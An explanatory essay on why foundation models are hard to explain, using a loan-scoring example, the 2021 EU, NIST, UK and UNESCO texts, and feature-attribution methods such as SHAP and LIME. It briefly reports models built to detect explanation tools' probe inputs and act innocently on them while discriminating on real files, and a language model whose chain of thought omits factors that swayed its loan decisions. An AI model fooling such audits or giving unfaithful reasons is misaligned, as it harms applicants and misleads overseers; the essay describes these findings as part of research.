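# Why foundation models became harder to explain, and how expectations of explainability changed from 2021 to 2023

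## What does it mean to explain a model, and what is different about a foundation model?

A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains on very broad data and that other people adapt to many tasks. The best known are large language models, which read and write text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for what a model did, and foundation models have little of it. Their developers can describe how they built a model and how well it does on tests, but often cannot explain in any detail why it gave one answer and not another. Newer models still have this problem. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, it is often difficult to predict how and why such models behave in certain ways, "even for developers".

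In 2020, the American company OpenAI presented GPT-3, the language model that first showed how wide a range of tasks one system could handle. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The Stanford group and the officials who drafted AI rules in 2021 were therefore writing before most of the public had used such a model. European Union law later adopted a related category, the general-purpose AI model. It also distinguishes the provider, which develops a model or system, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work.

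### A loan decision with an exact reason

A lender might score loan applications by adding and subtracting points. Every applicant starts at 620. One applicant gains 60 for income, loses 90 for missed payments and loses 20 for a short history at their current address. That leaves 570, and the lender refuses anyone below 600.

| Change to the file | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | Refusal |
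| No missed payments | 660 | Approval |
| No short address history | 590 | Refusal |
| Neither mark against the applicant | 680 | Approval |

The missed payments decided the outcome, and anyone can check this by hand. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local explanations, which account for one decision, from global explanations, which cover how the model works overall. The scorecard offers both, because the same short list of points determines the outcome for every applicant.

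Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) gives the traditional usage, in which a small decision tree is interpretable because a reader needs no further tool to understand it, while explainability applies when a model is so complex that somebody has to use a second method to explain it. Usage is loose, however, and Zhao and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms. Transparency, by contrast, means disclosing information about a system, such as its data, test results and known limits. A lender could publish all of that and still not know why its system turned down a particular applicant.

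Even an exact reason does not serve everyone equally well. A developer wants to find faults, such as whether the address penalty picks up something other than risk. An auditor or banking supervisor wants to know whether the stated reason is the one the model actually used. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, discusses this concern alongside the applicant's wish to know why. The applicant also needs something to act on. These needs can conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out, for example, that the formal documentation regulators ask for may be at odds with the simplicity end users want. The interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that, in practice, engineers and data scientists were the main users of local explanations, which they used to check models before release. Organisations seldom passed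 these explanations on to the people affected by the decisions.

The applicant's need is the easiest to get wrong. When US lawmakers amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, they named "short residence in the area" as a reason a refused borrower would benefit from knowing. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the passage. For the applicant above, that reason would be true but nearly useless, because she could wait out the address penalty, apply again, score 590 and be refused again.

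In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied the same gap in systems of fixed rules, including the eligibility rules for US public housing. In one test case, a language model correctly explained that a family's assets exceeded the limit. The explanation was accurate, but reducing the assets would not have helped, because the family also owned a suitable home, which was enough on its own to disqualify it. In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95 percent of the possible refusals with two or more reasons could not be reversed by fixing any one of them. These percentages are based on all combinations the rules allow, so they don't show how often real applicants face this problem.

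### Explanations that come afterwards

Few modern models are as easy to read as a scorecard, so people usually rely on post hoc explanations, in which a separate method accounts for the output after the model has produced it. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. For the scorecard, the shares relative to its starting score are the points themselves (+60, −90 and −20). In a more complicated model, the effect of one item depends on the others, so the method has to estimate the shares.

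*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, because the judge has no sign that it shouldn't be trusted.

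People also can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, since sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. User satisfaction, and even improved user performance, is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness.

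They also caution advocates of inherently interpretable models that this interpretability must be tested, since researchers had treated attention weights, which set how much a language model draws on each word while processing another, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on them. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. That degree remains difficult to measure because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem.

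### The same file in front of a language model

Suppose the lender now gives the applicant's file to a language model and asks for a recommendation, and the model recommends refusal. Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines and transforms them using parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. The developer set their values during training by having the model predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, and the process repeats until the recommendation is complete.

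At no stage did anybody write a rule about missed payments, and no parameter holds the minus 90.

A language model also lacks the scorecard's closed list of possible reasons. The scorecard can count only three things, whereas a language model processes the whole text, including how the applicant writes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, altering one attribute at a time. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved applications 4.8 percentage points more often when they suggested good English, and 4.4 points more often when the tone was formal. It seldom cited either as a justification in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer.

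With a language model, the weight of each feature has to be estimated, which takes many runs of the model. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method, to language models that judged loan applications with 21 features. SHAP swaps features in and out of an application and records how the prediction changes. The paper's reduced version used 4 random orders of swapping, 22 steps in each order and 5 stand-in borrowers at each step, so explaining a single application took 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 runs of the model. The resulting feature rankings differed notably from those of a conventional model trained on the same loan records, so a lender could not use its old system's reasons to explain the language model's refusals.

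The most useful fact in the example was that the answer would have been yes without the missed payments. The lender could calculate this with the simpler model, but with a foundation model it has to delete the missed payments from the file and ask again, and the answer may vary even when the same file is submitted twice. One reason is that software often picks the next token partly by chance. Engineers can switch that off, but the answer may still vary, for a reason that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out, following work at the company Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this small difference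 can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. A borderline applicant's result could in principle depend on who else was using the service at that moment.

Wording can also change a model's decision. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite US consumer complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact, and then asked three AI systems what remedy each customer should get. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time. Some rewrites did alter facts, but decisions still differed among those that passed an independent check.

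The decisions are still not random. Priest's three systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to changes in the relevant facts than to changes in style. If the results for complaints also hold for loans, the lender could tell the applicant that her missed payments weighed heavily, and it would probably be right. But it could not say exactly how much they weighed or promise that nothing else in the file had counted.

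Some of the lost exactness can be recovered. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that engineers have built systems that return identical output however the server groups its requests. It also mentions that a provider may quietly replace the model behind an unchanged name, which a deployer can avoid by running its own copy. Repeatability lets an auditor rerun the case and get the same refusal, but it does not supply the list of points.

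### One model or many

The difficulty described so far would be the same for any large neural network trained only to judge loans. A foundation model adds another, because the lender's use is one among thousands. People adapt such a model by fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a task, or by prompting, which means describing the task in words. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and it could pick up a new task from a prompt, an ability its developers had neither trained it for nor anticipated. Bommasani and colleagues call this emergence. By 2021 almost all the leading language systems were adapted from a handful of models, which they call homogenization, and each system inherited the flaws of the model it was adapted from.

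In the report's section on interpretability, the Stanford group asks what a model can do, why it produces a given output, and how it does so internally. Research on the last question, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network, is now called mechanistic interpretability. It is trivial to say what a loan-scoring model can do. This was already hard for GPT-3, since nobody had a list of its abilities. Its performance also varied with small changes in the prompt. For example, its accuracy on a question about a film review depended on whether the prompt referred to the reviewer's sentiment or to "my overall feeling".

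The group concluded from this that foundation models have what it called a "one model–many models" nature. A model may apply a limited set of general mechanisms everywhere, in which case researchers who understood those mechanisms would understand its behaviour across tasks. Or it may resemble a large collection of separate experts. The group suggested that the parameters GPT-3 uses for arithmetic probably have little to do with those it uses to translate into French. To the extent that a model works like separate experts, an explanation of one use need not hold for another, and each adaptation needs its own study. If the lender fine-tuned the model on its own loans, or merely rewrote the prompt, even a careful account from the provider of how the model handles income in one setting might no longer hold.

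The group left open where real models lie between those poles. Later experiments put them somewhere in the middle, with messier results than either picture suggests. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for circuits, the small parts of a network that can reproduce its behaviour on a task. They scored each circuit so that 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit. In one Llama model from Meta, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and minus 0.17 on remembering which object was in which box. More surprisingly, circuits for variants of the same task often worked in only one direction. Across 136 pairs of variants that differed in phrasing, complexity or subject matter, each circuit worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one of the two did in 86, and neither did in 7.

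Whether a foundation model looks like one model or many also depends on the size of the components examined. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five models on six tasks. Switching off the large components behind one task hurt an unrelated task about as much as switching off the unrelated task's own components, which looks like one model. Single neurons were far more specific to a task, but the neurons involved varied from example to example. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of the circuit for any one example. Adaptation can change circuits too. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), a sparse circuit from a base model does not always carry over cleanly to the version that developers have trained further to follow instructions.

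These results are limited because Rai and colleagues and Li and Subramani tested small models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, on toy tasks. Li and Subramani also found that two standard methods picked out largely different circuits for the same task, so part of the variety may come from the methods themselves. Still, nothing in these results supports the hope that one good explanation of the base model would cover everything people build on it.

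The Stanford group argued that evidence of a model estimating race from the characters in a name could support a moral or legal duty to ban that model from work such as loan applications. But if the model is really many models, a search that found no such mechanism in one adaptation would rule it out only for that adaptation.

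## What were AI systems expected to explain in 2021?

Officials who wrote about explainability in 2021 seldom had to consider one model with thousands of uses. Most had in mind systems with a single job, such as a loan scorecard, that score people or sort things into categories. These systems are comparatively easy to explain, but even before ChatGPT, governments did not expect a full explanation of every decision. The expectations in their documents were conditional, and many were voluntary.

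Four documents give a fair picture of expectations at the time. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI, to publish guidance on explaining AI decisions. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act and gave its reasons in an *Explanatory Memorandum*. In September the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). In November the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI.

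| Document | Who explains | To whom | What | Force and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, draft AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | The organisation using it, and the authorities | How to interpret the output; performance and limits | A proposal; lighter duties or none for other systems |
| Phillips and colleagues, for NIST | A system that is meant to be explainable | Whoever the explanation is for | An output, a process or both | Voluntary; some systems need no explanation |
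| UK guidance | The organisation making the decision | The person affected | Reasons, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and impact | Advice on existing law |
| UNESCO recommendation | Developers, users and public bodies | The person affected | Reasons for decisions that affect people's rights | Voluntary; depends on context and impact |

None of the four would have kept every unexplainable system off the market, as IBM had said should happen.

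### The Commission's proposal

The Commission concentrated on "high-risk" AI systems, which it identified largely by their purpose, such as assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants or helping to examine asylum claims. For other systems, it proposed "only very limited transparency obligations", such as telling people they are dealing with a machine. It had considered mandatory requirements for all AI systems but decided against them.

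Article 13 was the draft Act's main provision on transparency. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper with Italy's comments on the draft, reproduces it in full. Providers would have to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". A "user" was any person or organisation using the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A lender that bought its scoring system from a software company would therefore be the user, and the software company would have to help it interpret a score of 570. Article 13 did not entitle the refused applicant to any information.

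Providers would also have to supply instructions for use that stated the system's purpose, its accuracy in testing, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and its performance on the groups of people it was meant for. All of this describes the system as a whole and would be the same for every applicant. The instructions would also have to describe any technical measures that help users interpret outputs, which was the closest they came to an individual explanation.

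A provider might have told the lender that one in eight borrowers with a score of 570 falls behind on repayments, and how accurate that estimate was in tests, without revealing that missed payments had lowered this applicant's score by 90 points. The lender could then arguably interpret the score and use it appropriately. It is hard to say whether regulators would have accepted this as "sufficiently transparent", because the draft did not define the phrase.

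Article 14, on human oversight, had the strongest language. The people overseeing a high-risk system had to be able to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system, interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they might trust it too readily, and override its output or stop it. "Fully understand" referred to what the system could and could not do, which is different from knowing why it refused a particular applicant. The duty also applied only "as appropriate to the circumstances", and overseers were to interpret outputs in the light of the tools and methods available. That last condition seems to limit the duty to what existing explanation methods allow, so a provider would be unlikely to break the rule by lacking a method that did not yet exist.

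The Commission openly asked for less than complete transparency. In its recitals, the paragraphs that give a law's reasons, it acknowledged that some systems may be incomprehensible to people or too complex for them, and proposed "a certain degree of transparency" to address this. It did use the word "explainable" in discussing policing, where it warned that systems that were not sufficiently "transparent, explainable and documented" could hamper a person's right to a defence and a fair trial. But it responded by classifying those systems as high-risk, which brought them under the same Articles 13 and 14 as the credit score.

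The Commission showed this restraint partly to protect business secrets. It promised to limit disclosure to "the minimum necessary information for individuals to exercise their right to an effective remedy", plus whatever supervisors needed for their work. It also left technical solutions to providers so that they could keep up with scientific progress. This was reasonable for a law meant to last, because a rule that named the explanation methods of 2021 would have become outdated. As a result, though, nobody could tell from the text how much explanation was enough.

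Small firms that built credit-scoring systems for their own use would have been exempt from the high-risk rules, because the Commission thought their impact was very limited and that applicants had alternatives. Two people with identical files who were both refused credit could therefore have had different protection, depending on the size of the lender.

None of this was law in 2021. The adopted version of the EU AI Act's Article 13 replaces "users" with "deployers" and will not apply to uses such as credit scoring until December 2027.

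### What critics of the draft saw

Lawyers saw the gap between transparency and explanation within months. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) sorted the information that providers had to produce by who would receive it. The most revealing material, including the system's general logic, its main assumptions and the trade-offs its designers had made, belonged in the technical documentation, which providers had to show only to regulators and bodies that check compliance. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems could assess their own compliance, so no outside body would check these systems before sale.

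Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to define the rules in detail. A provider that followed their standards would be presumed to comply with the law. In theory a provider could interpret the Act for itself, but following the standards would be cheaper and safer. They concluded that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur". The Commission expected the first standards in 2024 or 2025, so a provider in 2021 had no standard to consult on what Article 13 required.

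The rules on human oversight had a similar gap. Providers had to design systems that people could oversee, but the organisations using them only had to follow the providers' instructions, and a provider willing to take legal risks could write undemanding ones. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, a leaked version of the draft from January 2021 had also required that staff overseeing a system be free to disregard its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The Commission dropped this requirement and let each organisation using a system decide how to organise oversight. A loan officer who understood that a score was wrong might still have hesitated to say so for fear of the consequences.

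Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the Act might reduce how much explanation people received. The Commission wanted one set of rules across Europe, and EU law can oblige countries to set aside national rules in a field that the Union has fully harmonised. France already had rules on algorithmic transparency in its public sector that covered more than high-risk systems. They thought it legally uncertain whether France could keep these rules. Still, they considered it sensible to set different rules for different levels of risk.

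At least one government, Italy's, was also uneasy. In its comments in the paper from the Council of the European Union, it wrote that "transparency shall be combined with intelligibility" and proposed that users should also "clearly understand the data management process" behind a system. Evidently it did not think that Article 13 already secured this. Even Italy's wording concerned how a system handles data in general, so an applicant would not have learned from it why she was refused.

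The Mozilla Foundation's *Navigating Transparency in EU's AI Act*, an undated essay, suggests filling the gap by requiring enough information about the model and the data for a human supervisor to reach an assessment without the machine. A scorecard meets this requirement because the supervisor can add up the points, but a system that supplies only a score and an error rate does not.

### Four principles from the US standards institute

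NIST is a measurement body, and its principles were not binding. Phillips and colleagues presented them as a guide for research and future measurement. In the opening summary, they recognised that "not all AI systems may require explanations" and limited the principles to systems intended or required to be explainable.

NIST's August 2020 draft of the first principle, as reported in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020), called for systems to deliver evidence or reasons "for all their outputs". In the final version, this became "outputs and/or processes". NIST's definition of a process includes documentation about a system and information about the data its developers used. A provider could therefore satisfy the first principle with a model card, a standard document describing a model, without explaining any outputs. NIST loosened the wording more than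 a year before ChatGPT was released.

The four principles are easiest to follow with the loan applicant in mind.

The **explanation** principle requires a system to supply some evidence or reason for its output or process. It sets no standard for the quality of that explanation. "Refused because of missed payments" would satisfy it, but so would a false or unintelligible statement.

An explanation is **meaningful** if the person it is intended for can understand it. The lender's engineer might want the full table of points, while the applicant might want one sentence. Phillips said in a statement quoted by Nextgov that an explanation good enough for an engineer "might not work for someone with a different background".

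**Explanation accuracy** means that the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how its process works. This is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. It is separate from whether the decision was right, so a lender can accurately explain a bad decision.

**Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. Similarly, a credit model built on domestic records might decline to score someone who arrived in the country last month.

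A more accurate explanation can be harder to understand, so the institute let the required level of detail vary with the audience. The institute also had no settled way to tell whether a system met the principles. Researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy, and Phillips and colleagues knew of so little work on evaluating knowledge limits that they left the topic out of their survey of methods.

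They also judged people by the same standard and found that people did poorly. People's explanations of their own judgments are "largely unreliable", and putting a judgment into words can make the judgment itself worse. One line of research found that most of the ways forensic scientists explained evidence to juries were misleading or confusing. A loan officer who refused the same applicant after an interview might also have given a reason that was not the real one. A perfect explanation is therefore an odd benchmark for machines, though this doesn't excuse opaque ones.

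### The person affected

The British guidance and the UNESCO recommendation started from the person on the receiving end, whom the Commission had largely left out.

The UK guidance asked organisations to be transparent and accountable, to consider their context, and to reflect on how their system affects individuals and society. According to Phillips and colleagues, it separates explanations of an outcome from explanations of a process, and covers six topics. To explain the rationale, the lender would tell the loan applicant that her missed payments put her below the cut-off, and to explain responsibility, it would tell her who made which decisions about the system. It could also explain what data it used, and what it had done to make the system fair and safe and to consider its impact. Only the rationale has to come from the model, so the lender can explain the rest from its own files even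 if the model is opaque.

The guidance did not rule out opaque models, but it advised organisations to think through the risks before choosing one and to add separate tools to help explain its results. The guidance itself was not binding, but it was meant to help organisations follow data protection law, which was binding.

UNESCO's text came closest to a general expectation that AI decisions be explained. UNESCO asked AI developers and users to commit to explainable algorithms, and wanted people to have access to the reasons for decisions that affect their rights and freedoms. A decision should come with a meaningful explanation unless its effect on the person is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. By that standard, someone would probably be owed an explanation for a refused mortgage but not for a film recommendation. UNESCO also wanted the level of explainability to suit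 the context, and accepted that explainability might have to yield to privacy, safety or security. Member states were to apply the recommendation voluntarily, so a mortgage applicant could not enforce it in court.

UNESCO's wording, NIST's abandoned phrase "all their outputs" and the words "fully understand" in Article 14 show that many officials in 2021 regarded explanation as the proper aim. They are weak evidence that anyone had to explain a system fully. Where an individual had a legal claim to reasons in 2021, it came from older data protection and credit laws, which all these texts left in place.

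### The systems that drafters had in mind

Text generators such as GPT-3 could fall within the Commission's definition of an AI system because they produce content. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reproduces that definition beside Parliament's later amendments. It covered software that generates "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for a given set of "human-defined objectives".

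The duties depended on a system's intended purpose. The provider had to name that purpose, test the system's accuracy against it, choose training data to suit it and report performance on the people the system was meant for. A company selling credit scores can do all of this, but the developer of a model that writes poems, summarises contracts and judges loan files has no single purpose to name and no particular group of people to test it on. A lender that uses such a model to assess loans has a purpose, but it did not train the model and may know little about the training data.

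Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed the misfit while discussing a simpler duty that the draft placed on the provider, to tell people that they are talking to a machine. If somebody uses GPT-3 to write Twitter posts, it is unclear who the provider is, because OpenAI offers a "raw" model and the customer decides what to do with it. The two authors asked, not very seriously, whether GPT-3 should end every text with "#bot". They suggested possibly dropping the sharp distinction between provider and user.

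The American examples support the same conclusion. Phillips and colleagues' examples of AI output are an approved or denied loan, recommended films, grammar corrections, the label on an object or a spam message, and the course of a self-driving car. Most explanations at the time were fixed statements that came with such an output. Phillips and colleagues also imagined explanations as conversations, in which a person asks follow-up questions and the machine asks some in return. In September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they wrote that, to their knowledge, these "do not yet exist".

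### What a lender could deliver in practice

A lender that used a scorecard could satisfy even the strictest reading of all four documents, because it could give the applicant her exact points, show its staff how it calculated her total, and let a supervisor recalculate it.

Many lenders would have had a more complicated model, perhaps from an outside supplier. They could still use post hoc methods, several of which require only that the lender can submit files and see the results, not inspect the model itself. Two common choices were LIME and SHAP, the feature-attribution method from the loan study above. To explain one decision, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula to those outputs, which is valid only for similar files, and uses the formula to estimate the importance of each feature. Because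 the scorecard is already a simple formula, LIME should find that missed payments weigh far more in it than a short address history.

The lender could also offer a counterfactual, a changed version of the file that would have led to a different decision. The refused applicant would have been approved if she had missed no payments, or if her income had been high enough to earn 30 more points, just enough to reach the threshold. Phillips and colleagues note that one decision often has several very different counterfactuals, while a method usually presents just one, ideally the closest to the original file. The choice matters to the applicant because she may be able to find a better-paid job but cannot undo missed payments. Lenders and their suppliers also had a reason of their own to like counterfactuals, because they need not reveal how the model works.

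With such tools, a lender in 2021 could give a refused applicant her main reasons and one route to approval. It could also give its staff error rates and warnings about unsuitable cases, and keep documentation for its supervisor. But it could not guarantee that the reasons were the true ones. Phillips and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers built models to detect the artificial files that a tool like LIME submits. The models made innocuous decisions on those files while still discriminating on real ones. A lender that bought such a model from a dishonest supplier could have run the standard tools and, in good faith, misinformed every applicant it refused.

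## Can an output be traced to parts of the input or to the training data?

A dishonest supplier can fool SHAP and LIME, which trace an output to parts of the input. Both methods also have limits even when everyone is honest, and these limits matter more for a language model than for a scorecard. Other methods trace an output to the examples the model learned from. Either kind of trace can be useful evidence, but neither is as exact as the loan applicant's 90 points.

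### Sharing out the credit for "not good"

SHAP takes its arithmetic from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the players are the features of the input and the payoff is the model's output. Each feature's share is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

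$\phi_i$ is the share of feature $i$, such as one word. $F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any subset of them that leaves out $i$. Vertical bars give the number of members in a set. $f(S)$ is the model's output when it receives only the features in $S$, and the square brackets contain the change in output when $i$ is added to them. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it (3! is 3 × 2 × 1), and 0! counts as 1. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A feature's share is therefore the average change it makes to the output when features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

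Suppose a model estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and the review consists of the words "not good".

| Words the model receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

The two words can be added in only two orders. If "not" comes first, it changes the probability by −0.1, and "good" then changes it by −0.3. If "good" comes first, it changes the probability by +0.4, and "not" then changes it by −0.8. The average for "not" is (−0.1 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.45, and the average for "good" is (0.4 − 0.3) / 2 = +0.05. These sum to −0.40, the change from 0.5 to 0.1.

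A reader would correctly learn that "not" did most to make the review negative. But the +0.05 for "good" is misleading, because it looks as if the word hardly matters. Adding "good" to an empty review raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, while adding it to "not" lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.1. The +0.05 is the average of these two large, opposite effects. If the two words had simply added their separate effects, the model would have given 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8. It gave 0.1. The difference of −0.7 comes from the combination of the words, and the formula assigns half of it to each.

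The reader also can't use the shares to work out how the probability would change if a word were deleted. A second model could give 0.5 with neither word, 0.05 with "not", 0.55 with "good" and 0.1 with both. Its shares would also be −0.45 and +0.05, but deleting "not" would raise its probability only to 0.55, compared with 0.9 for the first model.

A better formula would not solve this. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only shares that add up to the output, give absent features nothing, and never reduce a feature's credit when its contribution grows. But any method that gives each word a single number has to assign the −0.7 to individual words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" credit for the positive rating, although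 hiding "never" alone turns the rating negative.

LIME has the same problem. For text, it makes altered copies by hiding some words, and its formula adds up one weight per word. If it treated all four versions of "not good" equally, its weights would also be −0.45 and +0.05, but its formula would predict 0.275 for the full phrase, while the model gives 0.1. Lundberg and Lee found a way to weight the versions so that a LIME-style fit produces Shapley values, and called the method Kernel SHAP.

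### The cost of one explanation

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the features. Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, so $n$ features have $2^n$ of them. That is 4 for "not good", 1,024 for ten features and about 10^301 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which is more than any computer could evaluate.

In practice, people draw some orderings at random and average over those. With 100 orderings of 1,000 tokens, explaining one fixed answer still takes about 100,000 runs of the model, or about 28 hours if each run takes a second and they are done one after another. With only 21 features per loan application, AlMarri and colleagues needed 440 runs (four orderings of 22 steps, with five runs at each step).

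Researchers have since found methods that need less computation. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes software that first scores whole sentences and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. It also limits the number of altered texts to a multiple of the number of pieces, whereas LIME by default makes thousands however short the text is. At ten altered texts per piece, for instance, a prompt of 40 sentences would need 400 runs for the first pass. In tests on summarising and answering questions, the software's explanations were more faithful than those of existing tools.

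Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, looks directly for combinations of words such as "never fails". Earlier methods checked every possible combination and became impractical beyond about 20 features, but SPEX can handle about 1,000. A few combinations usually account for most of a language model's output, and SPEX chooses which words to hide so that it can find them without a full search. It still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features.

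Later in 2025, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues reduced the number of runs roughly tenfold with their method *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning this kind of pattern, so ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, trains many small trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the important combinations from the trees. It predicted the effect of hiding words about 15 to 25 percent better than a method that scores each word separately. The experiments used between 4,096 and 16,384 runs for a text of 256 words, which is still a lot of computation with a large model.

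Butler and colleagues report that SHAP was less accurate on this kind of test than always guessing the average output. The test is harsh, though, because it typically hides about half the words at once, and most people would want to know about smaller changes.

With access to a model's parameters, researchers can avoid most of the repeated runs. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) starts from the correct answer token and works backwards through the layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the input. It was the most faithful of the methods compared, including several based on gradients (measures of how the output reacts to tiny changes) and on attention weights. A lender that reaches a model only through the provider's online service could not use it. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes exact Shapley values without sampling, but it does so for a simpler stand-in model that works by finding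 similar stored examples, so the values describe the language model only as accurately as the stand-in does.

### Choices that computing power does not settle

A loan scorecard comes with a list of features, but with a text someone has to decide whether the features are tokens, words, phrases or sentences, and the choice changes the result. If "not good" is a single feature, its share is −0.40, which is clearer than separate shares of −0.45 and +0.05 for the two words. Grouping also has a mathematical advantage, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that shares for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions of correlated features, while shares for groups can. But larger groups give vaguer answers. If the applicant's whole paragraph about her missed payments received −0.3, she would not know whether the payments or her excuse had counted against her.

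The next choice is what to replace a hidden word with. Lundberg and Lee treat a missing feature as unknown and average over the values it might have had. To make this practical, users often assume that features are independent. Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, point out that this ignores correlations between features, which are strong in language. In the phrase "not good", replacing "not" with a random word may give "Tuesday good". Deleting "not" leaves "good", which reverses the claim instead of removing it. A blank marker avoids both problems but may produce text unlike anything the model has seen. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Towards Transparent AI*, still describe the right choice as unclear.

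*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes to deal with this during training. Under its definition, an explanation that relies on blanks is valid only if the model was trained on texts with blanks. Otherwise, the method partly measures the model's reaction to strange text. Developers could train new models this way, but that doesn't help anyone who has to explain a model already in use.

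Shapley's formula also needs a number, such as the probability of "positive" from a film-review model, and a free-form answer such as a letter of refusal doesn't supply one. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the usual solution is to keep the original letter fixed and measure how likely the model would have been to write it from each altered prompt. If the provider returns only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a similarity score to compare each new answer with the original. Some of these scores produced explanations close to those based on probabilities. The choice of score still matters, because a letter that approves a loan can share nearly all its words with one that refuses it.

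Even when an attribution method produces a number, "explain the answer" can mean several things. Each word that a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next word. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the question is what made "noir" likely as the next word, the attribution points largely to the French words before it. If the question is what in the prompt accounts for "noir", the same method points to "black", because only the prompt's tokens are allowed to receive credit.

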